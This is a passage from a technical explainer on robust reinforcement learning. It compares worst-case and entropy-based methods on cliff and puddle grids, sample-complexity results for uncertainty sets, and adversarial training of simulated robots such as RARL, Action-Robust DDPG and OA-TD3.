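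Their grid has three cliff cells in the middle of the bottom row, and the robot's target is the right-hand column. The robot's moves are deterministic. In one version, a fence removes the fatal action, so a robot beside the cliff has three actions instead of four. The highest possible entropy is $\ln 4$ (about 1.39) in an open cell and $\ln 3$ (about 1.10) beside the fence, so the largest available entropy bonus is $0.29\,\alpha$ lower at each step along the fence. As the temperature rises, the route that follows the policy's most likely actions moves further from the cliff and takes longer to reach the target.

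The effect also spreads outwards because cells next to the fence offer less entropy. The policy becomes less likely to enter them, which lowers the entropy available one cell further out. A worst-case backup similarly carries the penalty for a fall into neighbouring cells, but the cause is different. The entropy bonus depends only on the loss of an acceptable action, not on the damage a fall would do, so a fence in front of a harmless hole would have the same effect as one in front of a fatal drop.

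The second version has no fence, and the designer penalises falls instead. Here the bonus and the penalty work against each other, because the policy also earns entropy by giving some probability to the fatal step. At any fixed penalty, a high enough temperature makes the policy less safe, so the penalty has to grow with the temperature. Even with a fence, a very high temperature can leave the most likely route in the top left corner, away from the target.

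The entropy method is easier to use than an adversary because common learning algorithms already include the entropy bonus. However, the temperature does not correspond directly to a fault rate. A designer who expects the robot to lose control once in 200 moves can set $\kappa$ to 0.005, but would have to find a suitable temperature by experiment. The link between the bonus and resistance to noise is also mainly empirical, and Massiani and colleagues leave a precise theory to later work.

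### Routes in the Puddle World

Klima and colleagues also tested their backup on Puddle World, a grid with more routes to choose from. A robot travels from the top left corner to the bottom right. The rules are the same as in the cliff grid, except that the hazardous states are puddles instead of a cliff.

Two learning agents steer the robot together. One chooses between moving up, moving down and staying in the same row. The other can move left, stay in the same column, or move right by one or two cells. Together they have twelve possible moves, including diagonal ones. An attack takes over only one of the two agents, so it controls either the vertical or the horizontal part of the move. It can still reach further than on the cliff grid, because taking over the second agent lets it send the robot two cells to the right. This means the robot can be at risk from a puddle even when its cell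 doesn't touch one.

The Q-learning robot, with $\kappa = 0$, takes a short route close to the puddles. As $\kappa$ rises, the learned routes become longer and pass further from the puddles. Even at $\kappa = 0.001$, the robot takes a route that is just as short as the Q-learning robot's but further from the puddles.

The rule of thumb explains why such a small $\kappa$ is enough. The two routes are equally short, so the numerator is zero and so is the threshold. Q-learning assigns both routes the same value, so which one it picks depends on chance variation in training or on how the program breaks ties. Any $\kappa$ above zero makes the more exposed route worth slightly less. Once the estimates are accurate enough to show that difference, the robot takes the safer route.

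The cliff grid offers no such choice, because its only 13-move route runs along the edge. A robot trained at $\kappa = 0.001$ should behave like a Q-learner there, since the detour isn't worth the extra moves until $\kappa$ reaches about 0.002. Above that threshold, the robot has only two rows farther from the cliff to move into. Klima and colleagues say the cliff grid has "limited expressiveness" because it has few safe paths with low costs.

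This shows up in their comparison of trained policies under attack. They trained each method for 100,000 runs without attacks and then tested it for 50,000 runs with attacks, setting $\kappa$ to the true probability each time. On the cliff grid, the worst-case methods did well, but in some cases no better than SARSA or Expected SARSA. The route calculation suggests this is because exploring on 10% of moves, as those two methods did, is already enough to make them leave the edge, so a worst-case method often cannot improve on their route. In the Puddle World, the worst-case methods clearly outperformed the others, and the worst-case version of Q-learning did so at every attack probability tested.

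Because there are only a few routes, the designer doesn't need to know $\kappa$ exactly. An error in $\kappa$ does no harm unless it crosses a threshold between routes. By the calculation above, every value between about 0.002 and 0.04 leads to the same row of the cliff grid. Klima and colleagues trained policies at $\kappa = 0.1$ and tested them at nearby attack probabilities. The policies still beat the ordinary methods in most cases, although on the cliff grid they performed about as well as SARSA.

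Liu and colleagues also tested a worst-case policy on the standard cliff grid, but they report its returns and not its route. They trained it at $\kappa = 0.2$, which by the calculation above should put it on the top row. They tested it against random actions and against a fixed adversary that always moved the robot down. Overall, it earned much higher returns than a policy trained without an adversary.

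The fixed adversary is weaker than the one in the training model. In the start cell, moving down only pushes the robot against the wall, whereas the worst move is right, into the cliff. In the last column, moving down takes the robot closer to its goal. The test therefore measures protection against one particular fault, which is most harmful on the route the ordinary policy prefers.

### When the floor changes instead of the action

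Two other cliff tests use robust MDPs, in which the transition probabilities can vary within a set around an estimated model, called the nominal model. These tests are only analogous to tests of action perturbations, but the analogy is fairly close because a slip on these grids moves the robot to a neighbouring cell, as a different action would.

Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2024), in *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, introduce a method called EWoK, short for "estimated worst kernel". A kernel is the full list of transition probabilities. Instead of changing the backup, EWoK changes the experience from which an ordinary learner learns. After each action, a simulator draws several possible next states from the nominal model. EWoK then picks one of them at random, with a strong preference for states of low value:

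$$\text{probability of picking } s_i \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{v(s_i)-\bar v}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $v(s_i)$ is the current estimate of the state's value and $\bar v$ is the average over the states drawn. Wang and colleagues write $\tau$ as $\kappa$. This parameter is not the adversary strength and has the opposite effect, since a smaller value makes the method more pessimistic.

In their version of the cliff grid, the robot moves as intended with probability 0.9, in the opposite direction with probability 0.02, and to each side with probability 0.04. The rewards also differ from those in the standard grid. A fall gives a reward of −10, and reaching the goal gives 100. The discount factor is 0.8.

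Wang and colleagues first computed the best policy for the nominal model, and it followed the cliff edge. On the standard grid, a 4% chance of falling at each edge cell would make the detour much better than the edge route, but here a fall carries only a tenth of the standard penalty. The discount factor also favors the shorter route, because reaching the goal two moves later reduces its value by 36%. An expectation-based policy can therefore stay on the edge even when its model includes a lot of noise.

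They then built a worst-case world by raising the chance of moving towards the cliff as far as possible within the permitted set. The set contains all transition probabilities within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.4 from the nominal ones. For a robot moving right along the edge, this limit lets the chance of a fall rise from 4% to about 31%. An action adversary would need a strength of about 0.28 to produce the same risk. In this world, the best policy mostly avoided the cells beside the cliff.

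The robot's choice of move affects its risk of an immediate slip on this floor, but not the risk of an immediate takeover by an action adversary. If a robot at the edge moves up, its nominal probability of slipping down is 2%, rising to about 24% in the worst world. If it moves right, the probabilities are 4% and 31%. This difference gives the robot another reason to turn away from the cliff.

Wang and colleagues trained Q-learning with EWoK for 20,000 runs, using only next states drawn from the nominal model. The learned policy closely resembled the best worst-case policy and kept away from the cliff, even though EWoK could not make the floor as dangerous as the computed worst case. EWoK can select a fall only if the simulator has drawn one. With five candidates drawn per move, the chance that at least one was a fall was about 18% for a robot moving right along the edge.

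Wang and colleagues call the test a proof of concept. The method also needs a simulator that can repeat the same move from the same state several times, which a physical robot generally can't do.

*Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2025) reports a similar test in which the learner needs only one next state per move. Its grid, MiniCliff, has four cliff cells between the start and the goal. Ordinary moves earn −0.01, a fall earns −1 and the goal earns +1, with a discount factor of 0.9. In the nominal model, 10% of moves go in one of the three unintended directions, so a robot moving right along the edge has a 3.3% chance of falling on each move.

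The permitted set is based on the chi-square divergence, another measure of how far one distribution is from another. Its radius of 0.1 allows the chance of a fall to rise from 3.3% to about 9%. In an edge cell, this is about as harsh as an action adversary with a strength of 0.06, so the worst case is much milder than in the EWoK test. An ordinary Q-learner and the worst-case learner learned from the same stream of six million moves, and the worst-case learner's most common policy over 25 training runs still switched to a route that avoided the cliff.

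The ordinary policy earned more reward when the slip probability was near the 10% used in training. As the slip probability rose to 19.5%, the highest uniform slip rate in the permitted set, the worst-case learner stayed closer to the performance of the exactly computed worst-case policy. Both learners had trained on the same slips, so the difference in their routes came from planning for slips more harmful than those in the data.

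## How fast each policy learns

A robot that ends up on a safe route may have fallen many times before it found that route. Fast learning can mean few falls early in training, few runs to find the best policy, or little computation. A method can be fast in one sense and slow in another. Q-learning, for example, needs very little computation per move, but on the cliff grid it settles on the route along the edge and keeps falling for as long as it explores.

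The two kinds of policy have different targets, so a fair comparison of their learning speed measures how much experience each kind needs to reach its own target.

### The first hundred runs

Klima and colleagues compared Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA with worst-case versions of Q-learning and Expected SARSA, on the cliff grid and in the Puddle World. They recorded the average return over the first 100 runs, with training repeated 300 times, and over 100,000 runs, with training repeated 10 times. In one setting, the robot's actions always worked. In another, a random action replaced its choice on 10% of moves. In the harshest setting, an attacker controlled 10% of moves and picked the action with the lowest value in the table. Every method explored on 10% of moves, and the worst-case methods used $\kappa = 0.1$.

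The worst-case methods had the best returns over the first 100 runs, and their advantage was clearest under attack. Over 100,000 runs, they beat Q-learning and SARSA and did at least as well as Expected SARSA.

These returns come from robots that were still exploring, which favours a cautious route even without outside interference. The worst-case policy's lead over Q-learning might therefore not last once exploration stopped. The results don't count falls separately, but a fall lowers the return as much as a hundred moves do, so falls probably explain much of the early difference.

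The early lead makes sense because the worst-case backup spreads the penalty for a fall through the table more quickly. Suppose the table starts at zero and the robot falls from one edge cell for the first time. With a step size of 0.1, the entry for stepping down from that cell drops to about −10, and no other entry changes yet. The next time the robot enters the cell from a neighbouring one, the target for that move includes a share of the −10:

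| Method | Share of the penalty in the target |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | none |
| SARSA | all of it on one visit in forty, otherwise none |
| Expected SARSA | 2.5% |
| Worst-case Q-learning | 10% |
| Worst-case Expected SARSA | about 12% |

Q-learning ignores the penalty because another action in the cell has a higher value. SARSA passes the penalty one cell back only if the robot falls from the same cell again. Expected SARSA passes back a little of it on every visit, and the worst-case methods pass back four or five times as much. A robot using a worst-case method can therefore learn to turn away in the neighbouring cell without ever having fallen from there.

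After three falls from the same cell, the Q-value for stepping down is about −27. Worst-case Q-learning then deducts 2.7 points from any move into that cell, which is more than the 2 points lost on the detour's two extra moves. Expected SARSA would need 16 falls from that cell to deduct more than 2 points. Falls from other edge cells add to the deductions, so both methods would leave the edge sooner than calculated here, but worst-case Q-learning would still leave first.

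Neither method prevents the first fall from a new edge cell, because the untried step down still has a value of zero. The worst-case robot falls less often mainly because it enters fewer edge cells. Avoiding these cells matters more under attack, because once the table contains a fall from a cell, the attacker will choose that step every time it takes over there.

### How much computing pessimism adds

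When the rewards and transition probabilities are known, each round of Tessler and colleagues' exact method multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the method needs at most 66 rounds to reduce the error to a thousandth of its starting size, however strong the adversary is. Ordinary planning by repeated backups has the same guarantee, so pessimism by itself doesn't raise this limit.

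Worst-case planning can require more computation per round. In ordinary planning, a round is one sweep of backups through the table. In Tessler and colleagues' method, each round solves a complete decision problem. If the method needs 66 rounds of 66 sweeps each, the total is 4,356 sweeps. The softer version, which moves the adversary only a tenth of the way in each round, could need 688 rounds instead of 66.

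Most of this extra work is avoidable on a small grid. Tessler and colleagues mention that a method based on direct backups is easy to derive. It would need 66 sweeps, the same as ordinary planning, and its only extra step would be to look up the lowest entry in each cell as well as the highest. They focus on the slower procedure because it resembles methods used in continuous control, where a limited number of gradient updates to neural networks replaces the exact solution.

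Backups take more computation when the adversary can choose from a set of transition probabilities, because each backup must, in principle, search all permitted distributions over next states. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a standard result from optimisation to reduce this to a search for a single number. Computing time still depends on the shape of the set. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports training times for its algorithm on Frozen Lake, a grid of ice with holes in it. Training took longest with a chi-square set. It was faster when a penalty for moving away from the nominal model replaced the fixed limit on the adversary, because for some distance measures the worst case then has an explicit formula.

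A method that needs fewer runs may need more computing per run. Liu and colleagues' algorithm keeps a separate table for each of the 100 steps in a run. On the cliff grid, with 48 cells and 4 actions, it recalculates up to 19,200 entries after every run. Klima and colleagues' rule changes one entry per move, or about 15 in a typical run of a trained robot. Liu and colleagues' algorithm took roughly 5 seconds per 100 runs on one processor core. That is quick on this grid, but the computing time grows with the number of states, even if the robot visits only a few of them in each run.

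### How many runs an action adversary requires

Liu and colleagues' algorithm learns quickly because it keeps two estimates of every action value, an optimistic one that is deliberately too high and a pessimistic one that is deliberately too low. The robot picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate, which leads it to try actions it knows little about. The simulated adversary picks the action with the lowest pessimistic estimate. After each run, the gap between the two estimates for the start state gives an upper limit on how far the current policy is from the best one. This limit, which Liu and colleagues call a certificate, holds with high probability, and a designer can use it to decide when to stop training.

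Besides the limit on the number of runs, on the order of $SAH^3/\delta^2$, they prove a limit on *regret*. In each run, the learner's current policy falls short of the best worst-case value by some amount, and regret is the sum of these shortfalls. After $K$ runs it is at most on the order of

$$\sqrt{SAH^3K}$$

once $K$ is large, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per run therefore halves when the number of runs quadruples. This regret scores each policy against its worst adversary, so it doesn't count the falls that the robot suffers during training.

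Methods for general two-player games can solve the same problem, but the best guarantees that Liu and colleagues cite for them are worse by a factor of $A$ or $H^2$. The guarantee for their own simpler variant, which doesn't estimate transition probabilities, is also worse by a factor of $H^2$, or 10,000 when each run has 100 steps.

These formulas are useful for comparing how the need for data grows with problem size, but none of them predicts actual training time. For the cliff grid, with $S = 48$, $A = 4$ and $H = 100$, the best of them gives 192 million runs for an accuracy of 1 point out of 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. Klima and colleagues trained useful worst-case policies on the same grid in 100,000 runs.

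Liu and colleagues conclude that action-robust learning faces the same barriers as ordinary learning, but they take their lower limit from the case $\kappa = 0$, where the two problems are identical. So no algorithm can beat the limit at every adversary strength $\kappa$, though learning could still be easier at some $\kappa$ above zero.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, their algorithm converged in fewer runs than Klima and colleagues' rule, with both set to $\kappa = 0.2$. This is probably because Liu and colleagues' algorithm stores every transition, replans after each run and favours unfamiliar actions. Pessimism can't explain the difference, because both methods are pessimistic.

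### When small errors grow

Shi and colleagues asked whether learning a policy robust to changed transition probabilities takes more data. They assumed a simulator that returns a sample next state for any state and action, so the learner can collect data about a state without having to reach it first. The answer depended on how they measured the distance between the nominal model and the worst case.

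*Total variation* distance is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. With a set of radius $\rho$ in this measure, the number of samples needed is on the order of

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\delta^2}\,\min\left\{\frac{1}{1-\gamma},\,\frac{1}{\rho}\right\}$$

Ordinary learning corresponds to $\rho = 0$, where the minimum is $1/(1-\gamma)$. So by this formula, a worst-case learner never needs more samples than an ordinary learner, and may need far fewer. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\rho = 0.1$, it needs a tenth as many.

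The worst-case policy takes less data to learn because the adversary limits how much states can differ in value. If the adversary can move 10% of the probability anywhere, it can send the robot from any state to the worst one about once every ten moves. Two states can then differ in value by at most about ten moves' worth of reward, so the learner has less random variation to average out.

With a chi-square set of radius around 1, by contrast, a worst-case learner needs $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as many samples as an ordinary one, or 100 times as many at $\gamma = 0.99$. This is because a chi-square or Kullback–Leibler set can multiply the probability of a rare event, which also multiplies any error in estimating that probability.

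The slippery cliff grid of the EWoK test shows how large this effect can be. The true chance of a fall beside the cliff was 4%, and the Kullback–Leibler set raised it to about 31%. A learner that estimated 3% would calculate a worst case of about 28%, so an error of 1 percentage point becomes about 3. A total variation set adds the same amount to both probabilities, so the error stays at 1 point. An action adversary doesn't enlarge such errors either, because it only takes an average, with known weights, of two actions' transition probabilities.

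*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent limits on the number of samples needed with Kullback–Leibler sets. That number depends on the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. On the EWoK grid this probability is 0.02 and the discount factor is 0.8, so by these results robust learning needs no more samples than ordinary learning as long as the radius is below 0.02. At the radius of 0.4 used in the EWoK test, the formula for the minimum number of samples gives about three times the ordinary figure, ignoring constants. Above a radius of about 3.9, the adversary can make any possible next state certain, so exact probabilities no longer matter. The learner then only has to see each possible outcome once, which takes roughly 50 samples per action in each state.

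These results all use discounting. For tasks that never end and are scored by average reward per step, *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a lower bound with an extra term for robustness, which grows with the radius of the uncertainty set and with the square of how much the starting state can matter. The discounted case needs fewer samples, and the paper attributes this difference to how the uncertainty sets are specified.

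### States that training never reaches

A physical robot can collect samples from a state only after reaching it, and the worst case may involve states that it never reaches in ordinary conditions.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-state example in which a robot cannot learn the best worst-case policy, however long it trains. In the good state, the robot earns 1 per step, and both of its actions keep it there. In the bad state, it earns nothing, and one action is more likely than the other to bring it back. The robot starts in the good state, so it never sees the bad one in training. But the adversary can move it to the bad state with probability $\rho$, and the best worst-case policy has to use the right action there. The robot cannot find out which action that is, so its regret grows in proportion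 to the number of runs. The problem is easy with a simulator that can start in the bad state.

Making the bad state reachable doesn't help much if visits are very rare. If a robot's chance of slipping into it at each step is $2^{-H}$, where $H$ is the number of steps per run, then with 20 steps per run that chance is about one in a million.

Lu and colleagues prove that the difficulty disappears for total variation sets if no reward is below zero and the worst possible state has a value of zero, such as when a robot is wrecked and can earn nothing more. The learner doesn't need to know how to act in that state, because no action there makes a difference. Under this condition, their algorithm needs on the order of $SAH^2\min\{H, 1/\rho\}/\delta^2$ runs, which again falls as the adversary gets stronger. The condition fails for a robot that survives its fall with a damaged wheel, since it would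 need to know how to drive with the damage.

He et al. measure the difficulty of learning with a ratio $C$. For each policy and state, they divide the probability of being in that state under the worst case by the probability of being there in training, and $C$ is the largest result. Without an adversary, $C$ is 1. They prove that their algorithm's regret over $K$ runs grows with $\sqrt{CK}$, and that no algorithm can improve on this dependence in general. The number of runs needed therefore grows in proportion to $C$. They also construct problems in which $C$ is exponential in the number of actions, for uncertainty sets defined by total variation, Kullback–Leibler or chi-square divergence. In a simulated task with six states, raising $C$ while keeping the number of runs fixed made the learned policy worse.

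Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, give limits that don't depend on any such ratio. They argue that rarely visited states don't cause problems for chi-square and Kullback–Leibler sets. Their Kullback–Leibler limit contains the factor $e^{2H^2}$, which has 87 digits for a run of ten steps. Their chi-square limit looks much better because it grows only as $H^5(1+\rho)SA/\delta^2$, but it is hard to reconcile with He and colleagues' result.

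An example suggests that the chi-square limit can't hold in general. A robot moves down a corridor, and at each step a fair coin decides whether it continues or leaves for a safe place with full reward. At the end of the corridor are two doors, one worth half the reward and the other worth nothing. A chi-square set of radius 1 allows a worst case in which the robot always continues, so the best worst-case policy depends on choosing the right door. With 20 coin flips, the robot reaches the doors in about one in a million training runs. Each additional flip doubles the expected number of runs needed to reach them, so that number eventually outgrows any fixed power of the corridor's length. Some condition on how often training reaches the important states therefore seems necessary.

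### Trying the harmful actions

An adversary over actions is easier to learn about because it can only make the robot do things the robot could do itself. It would be harmless in Lu and colleagues' example, where neither action leaves the good state. A takeover with probability $\kappa$ shifts at most $\kappa$ of the probability over next states, so every world in the action model also lies in a total variation set of radius $\kappa$. But that set also includes jumps that no action could cause, and Lu and colleagues' example depends on one. The argument that learning under total variation needs fewer samples relies on similar jumps to the worst state, so it doesn't apply to action adversaries either.

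The robot still has to try the harmful actions often enough. Suppose it explores on 10% of its moves, and an adversary with $\kappa = 0.1$ needs two downward pushes in a row to reach some state. The adversary succeeds once in 100 attempts, while random exploration produces the same two moves once in 1,600. For three pushes in a row, random exploration produces the sequence 64 times less often than the adversary does. A learner that relies on random exploration may therefore have little experience of the states an attack would lead to.

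Liu and colleagues avoid this gap by carrying out the adversary's action with probability $\kappa$ during training. As the estimates improve, the robot visits each state about as often as it would under a real attack, so the data cover the situations that matter for the worst case. The robot also has more accidents in training, because at $\kappa = 0.2$ one move in five is the most harmful the algorithm can find. That is acceptable in a simulator but not on a machine that a fall could break. Klima and colleagues' rule avoids these extra accidents, but the robot may take longer to learn about the states that attacks would lead to.

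## Continuous control in simulation and on physical pendulums

On a grid, finding the worst action means picking the lowest of four numbers. A walking robot's actions can't all be listed, because each joint takes any torque between −1 and 1. Even with only 21 torque levels per joint, a hopping robot with three joints would have 9,261 possible actions in every state. A two-legged walker with six joints would have about 86 million, and a four-legged robot with eight joints about 38 billion. The states don't fit in a table either, since joint angles and speeds vary continuously and the robot rarely returns to exactly the same ones.

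Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same problem finding the best action. A common solution is to train two neural networks. The *critic* estimates the value of any action in any state, and the *actor* outputs an action. The critic's slope indicates whether a little more torque at a joint would raise or lower the estimated value, and training uses this slope to adjust the actor toward actions with higher estimated value.

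A worst-case method must also find the minimum value. Some researchers train another network to lower the value, and others run a new search for the minimum in each backup. If a machine's dynamics are simple enough, researchers can also derive a formula for the worst disturbance.

### An adversary that pushes the robot

In 2017, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* adapted Morimoto and Doya's game between an actor and a disturber, using neural networks for both players. The method, called RARL, alternates between training the robot against a fixed adversary and training the adversary against a fixed robot. The adversary earns a point for every point the robot loses. The adversary has to keep learning because a robot that always faced the same one could learn behavior that works only against that opponent.

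RARL's adversary applies outside forces, for example to the hopper's foot, so its results apply to action perturbations only by analogy. The paper also considers giving the adversary the same actions as the robot, as an action adversary has, and compares this to a student and an instructor fighting over a dual-control car. RARL uses outside forces instead because a designer can aim them at the robot's weak points and give the adversary powers that the robot lacks.

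For each of five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, the experiments compared 50 RARL policies with 50 trained by the same algorithm without an adversary, each from a different random start. On InvertedPendulum, where a cart balances a pole, both methods scored the same. On the other four tasks, RARL had the higher mean return even when nothing disturbed the robot.

The best single policies differed less than the means did. RARL's best policy was 8% better on Walker2d, a two-legged walker, and 7% better on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, but about 1% worse on Hopper and Swimmer. RARL's higher mean on those last two tasks must therefore come from its other training runs, so the adversary probably helped mainly by making bad runs rarer.

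RARL policies kept more of their return when the robot's mass or the friction of the floor differed from training. They also did better against a new adversary trained to defeat the finished policy. But according to the paper, very large adversarial forces make learning unstable, and an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the robot from doing its task.

### How Action-Robust DDPG learns

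Tessler and colleagues replaced outside forces with interference in the robot's own actions. They started from DDPG, short for deep deterministic policy gradient, a standard method with one actor and one critic. Action-Robust DDPG adds an adversary network, which has the same input as the actor and also outputs an action. Training repeats these steps:

1. The program chooses a joint action, which is either the actor's or the adversary's in the probabilistic model and a blend of both in the noisy model.
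2. The program adds exploration noise, carries out the action and stores the state, action, reward and next state in a memory.
3. It draws a batch of stored moves. It shifts the actor towards actions with a higher value and corrects the critic towards a new target. It does this $N$ times.
4. It draws another batch and shifts the adversary once, towards actions with a lower value.

Both players use the same critic. In the probabilistic model, the critic's target is

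$$r + \gamma\big[(1-\kappa)\,Q(s', f(s')) + \kappa\,Q(s', \bar f(s'))\big]$$

where $f$ is the actor and $\bar f$ the adversary. This is Klima and colleagues' backup with the two networks' outputs in place of the maximum and the minimum. As on the grid, an action has the same consequences whoever chooses it, so one critic is enough. The actor takes account of later attacks only through the critic's values.

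The minimum is now only as low as the adversary network can make it. Suppose the reward is 3, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $\kappa$ is 0.1. If the critic assigns a value of 300 to the actor's next action and 250 to the worst available action, the target is about 295. If the lowest value the adversary has found is 290, the target is about 299, and the actor trains on values that are too high. An adversary trained by gradient descent can also stop at a local minimum and miss a lower one.

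In the noisy model, the critic estimates the value of the blended action, and both players' policies are updated using the critic's gradient at that action. With neural networks, training is not guaranteed to converge in either model.

### What the 2019 experiments measured

Tessler and colleagues tuned the method on Hopper. They tried $\kappa$ values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, and 2, 5, 10 or 20 actor updates per adversary update. For exploration, they tried no added noise, noise added to the actions, and noise added to the network weights. They trained each configuration five times from different random starts and tested each finished policy over 100 runs. The baseline was ordinary DDPG with noise on the weights, the best version of DDPG in their experiments.

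The Hopper tests used body masses that the robot had not encountered in training, with no adversary. In the comparison across tasks, a random action also replaced the robot's choice with varying probability. These tests measure how well the policy handles changed masses and random actions. They do not measure its return against a worst-case adversary, although the method trains for that.

In the probabilistic model, performance peaked at a $\kappa$ between 0.1 and 0.15. The noisy model often performed about as well, but its results had no clear relation to $\kappa$, and small changes in the settings could change performance radically. Tessler and colleagues chose $\kappa = 0.1$ for both models, with ten actor updates per adversary update in the probabilistic model and one in the noisy model.

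They then kept these settings for the other MuJoCo tasks. In most of them, both models beat ordinary DDPG, with and without perturbation. This is better evidence than the result on Hopper, where trying many configurations gave the robust method more chances to do well by luck. Still, five training runs per configuration are few, given that RARL's developers thought they needed to train 50 policies on these tasks.

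The probabilistic model did worse than ordinary DDPG on InvertedPendulum. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the settings, which came from Hopper, may not suit this task, or that an adversary with $\kappa = 0.1$ may be too strong for a robot that has to balance a pole. The second explanation is plausible because a balancing task has many steps and little room for error. At $\kappa = 0.1$, the adversary controls three steps in a row about once every 1,000 steps. On the cliff grid, a crossing takes about 15 moves, so this would happen in only about one crossing in 80.

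### Why training against an adversary can help without one

In theory, a worst-case policy can't have a higher clean return than the best expectation-based policy. If it does in practice, ordinary training must have failed to reach the best policy, and the adversary must have helped the learner get closer. Tessler and colleagues suggest that planning for an adversary acts as *regularisation*, meaning a constraint that stops a learner from fitting accidents in its data. A critic often overestimates the value of a narrow range of torques. An ordinary actor learns to choose torques in that range, while an actor in the noisy model has to find an action that still works when the adversary shifts it.

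Exploration is another possible explanation, since the adversary makes the robot try actions its actor would never choose. On Hopper, the probabilistic method beat DDPG even without added exploration noise, so the adversary's actions provided enough variety.

To distinguish between the two explanations, Tessler and colleagues let only the actor control the robot during training but kept the worst-case backup. If regularisation were the whole cause, the gain should remain. It did remain in the noisy model, where letting the adversary act as well only made training slightly more stable. In the probabilistic model, the gain required both the worst-case backup and the adversary's actions.

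So regularisation is a reasonable explanation for the noisy model, but the probabilistic result is harder to interpret. When the adversary never acts, the robot loses the extra exploration, but the critic also loses its data on harmful actions. At $\kappa = 0.1$, a noisy adversary can shift a torque by at most 0.2, and ordinary exploration noise may cover much of that range. A probabilistic adversary can choose any torque, and if its actions are never carried out, the critic has no experience to correct its estimates of their values. The experiment therefore shows that the adversary's actions matter in the probabilistic model, but not whether this is because they help the robot find better behaviour or because they make the minimum accurate.

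Another test reversed the training ratio, giving the adversary many updates for each update of the actor. For exact solutions of the probabilistic model, it makes no difference which player responds to the other, but in practice the stronger adversary made performance worse. Tessler and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The total number of training steps was the same, so the actor had far fewer updates, which alone might explain the drop. A fast-learning adversary might also push both players into a poor solution early on.

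### Searching for the worst shift

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) does not use an adversary network, because training one takes extra experience. In its model, the adversary adds a shift $\delta$ to the action, and no component of the shift may exceed $\epsilon$. This limit is between 0.15 and 0.3 depending on the task, for torques between −1 and 1. A limit of 0.2 is somewhat harsher than the noisy model at $\kappa = 0.1$, where the shift reaches 0.2 only if the actor already uses full torque.

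The method trains a separate critic for the worst case, with the target

$$r + \gamma \min_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} Q_{\text{adv}}(s',\, a' + \delta)$$

where $a'$ is the policy's next action. To find the minimum, the program takes 15 to 20 small steps down the critic's slope and stays within the limit. The convergence proof assumes an exact minimum, whereas this search may stop at a local one.

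The actor follows a weighted mixture of an ordinary critic and the worst-case critic, with a weight of 0.4 to 0.6 on the ordinary one, so the policy is a compromise between clean return and return under attack. When the two critics push the actor in opposing directions, the program removes from each push the part that works against the other. Without this correction, the clean return on Hopper fell from 3,618 to 3,073.

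Nie and colleagues added their method to two standard algorithms, TD3 and PPO, and named the new versions OA-TD3 and OA-PPO. TD3 refines DDPG by training two critics and using the lower estimate to avoid overrating actions. PPO limits how much the policy can change in one update. Nie and colleagues trained each method at least ten times and compared theirs with ordinary training, training with random action noise, and Tessler and colleagues' two models, reporting the better of those two models' scores in each test.

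In the strongest attack, a program first trains a new critic against the finished policy and then uses it to find the most harmful shifts. The table gives each method's average return without an attack, followed by its return under this attack:

| Task | TD3 | TD3 with random noise | 2019 models, better score | OA-TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 5,548 / 719 | 5,330 / 2,130 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
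| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 3,830 / 1,064 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,887 / 778 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 11,167 / 2,902 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

OA-TD3 had the highest average in every column of the comparison, and its clean return was 12% to 24% above TD3's. Its lead under the strongest attack is less certain because its error margin overlaps with that of the best competing method on all four tasks. Although OA-TD3 was trained to withstand this attack, it still lost about three quarters of its clean return on every task except Ant, where it lost a little over half.

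OA-TD3's lead over TD3 is clearer against weaker attacks. On Walker2d, Nie and colleagues trained OA-TD3 for shifts of up to 0.2 and then varied the strength of the attack. With shifts of up to 0.1, OA-TD3's return was 4,099, or 87% of its return without an attack, while TD3's was 2,492. With shifts of up to 0.4, OA-TD3's return fell to 351 and TD3's to 95, so neither was of much use.

OA-PPO improved on PPO in the three tasks with published figures. Its largest gain was on Hopper, where its return under the strongest attack was 2,575, compared with 1,473 for ordinary PPO and 1,852 for the best competing version of PPO. Under the same attack, even ordinary PPO did better than OA-TD3 on Hopper and Walker2d, though it did worse on Ant, where its return fell to −114. The choice of underlying algorithm may therefore matter as much as worst-case training, although differences in training length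 make this comparison less exact.

The search makes training slower. For the same number of steps on Walker2d, OA-TD3 took 5.4 hours and TD3 took 1.9. However, OA-TD3 matched TD3's final clean return after about half a million steps, or 2.7 hours.

Nie and colleagues also trained policies to push a ball through a small maze. TD3's path ran close to the walls, where a disturbed action could cause a collision, while OA-TD3's path stayed farther away. The route changed in the same way on the cliff grid. The maze is a single example, and they show the paths but do not report how often each policy hit a wall.

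### How the 2019 models compare now

The 2019 models' scores in this comparison are hard to reconcile with the original results. Tessler and colleagues found gains over ordinary training on most tasks, even without perturbation. In Nie and colleagues' tests, the same models reached 13% of TD3's clean return on Ant and 15% on HalfCheetah.

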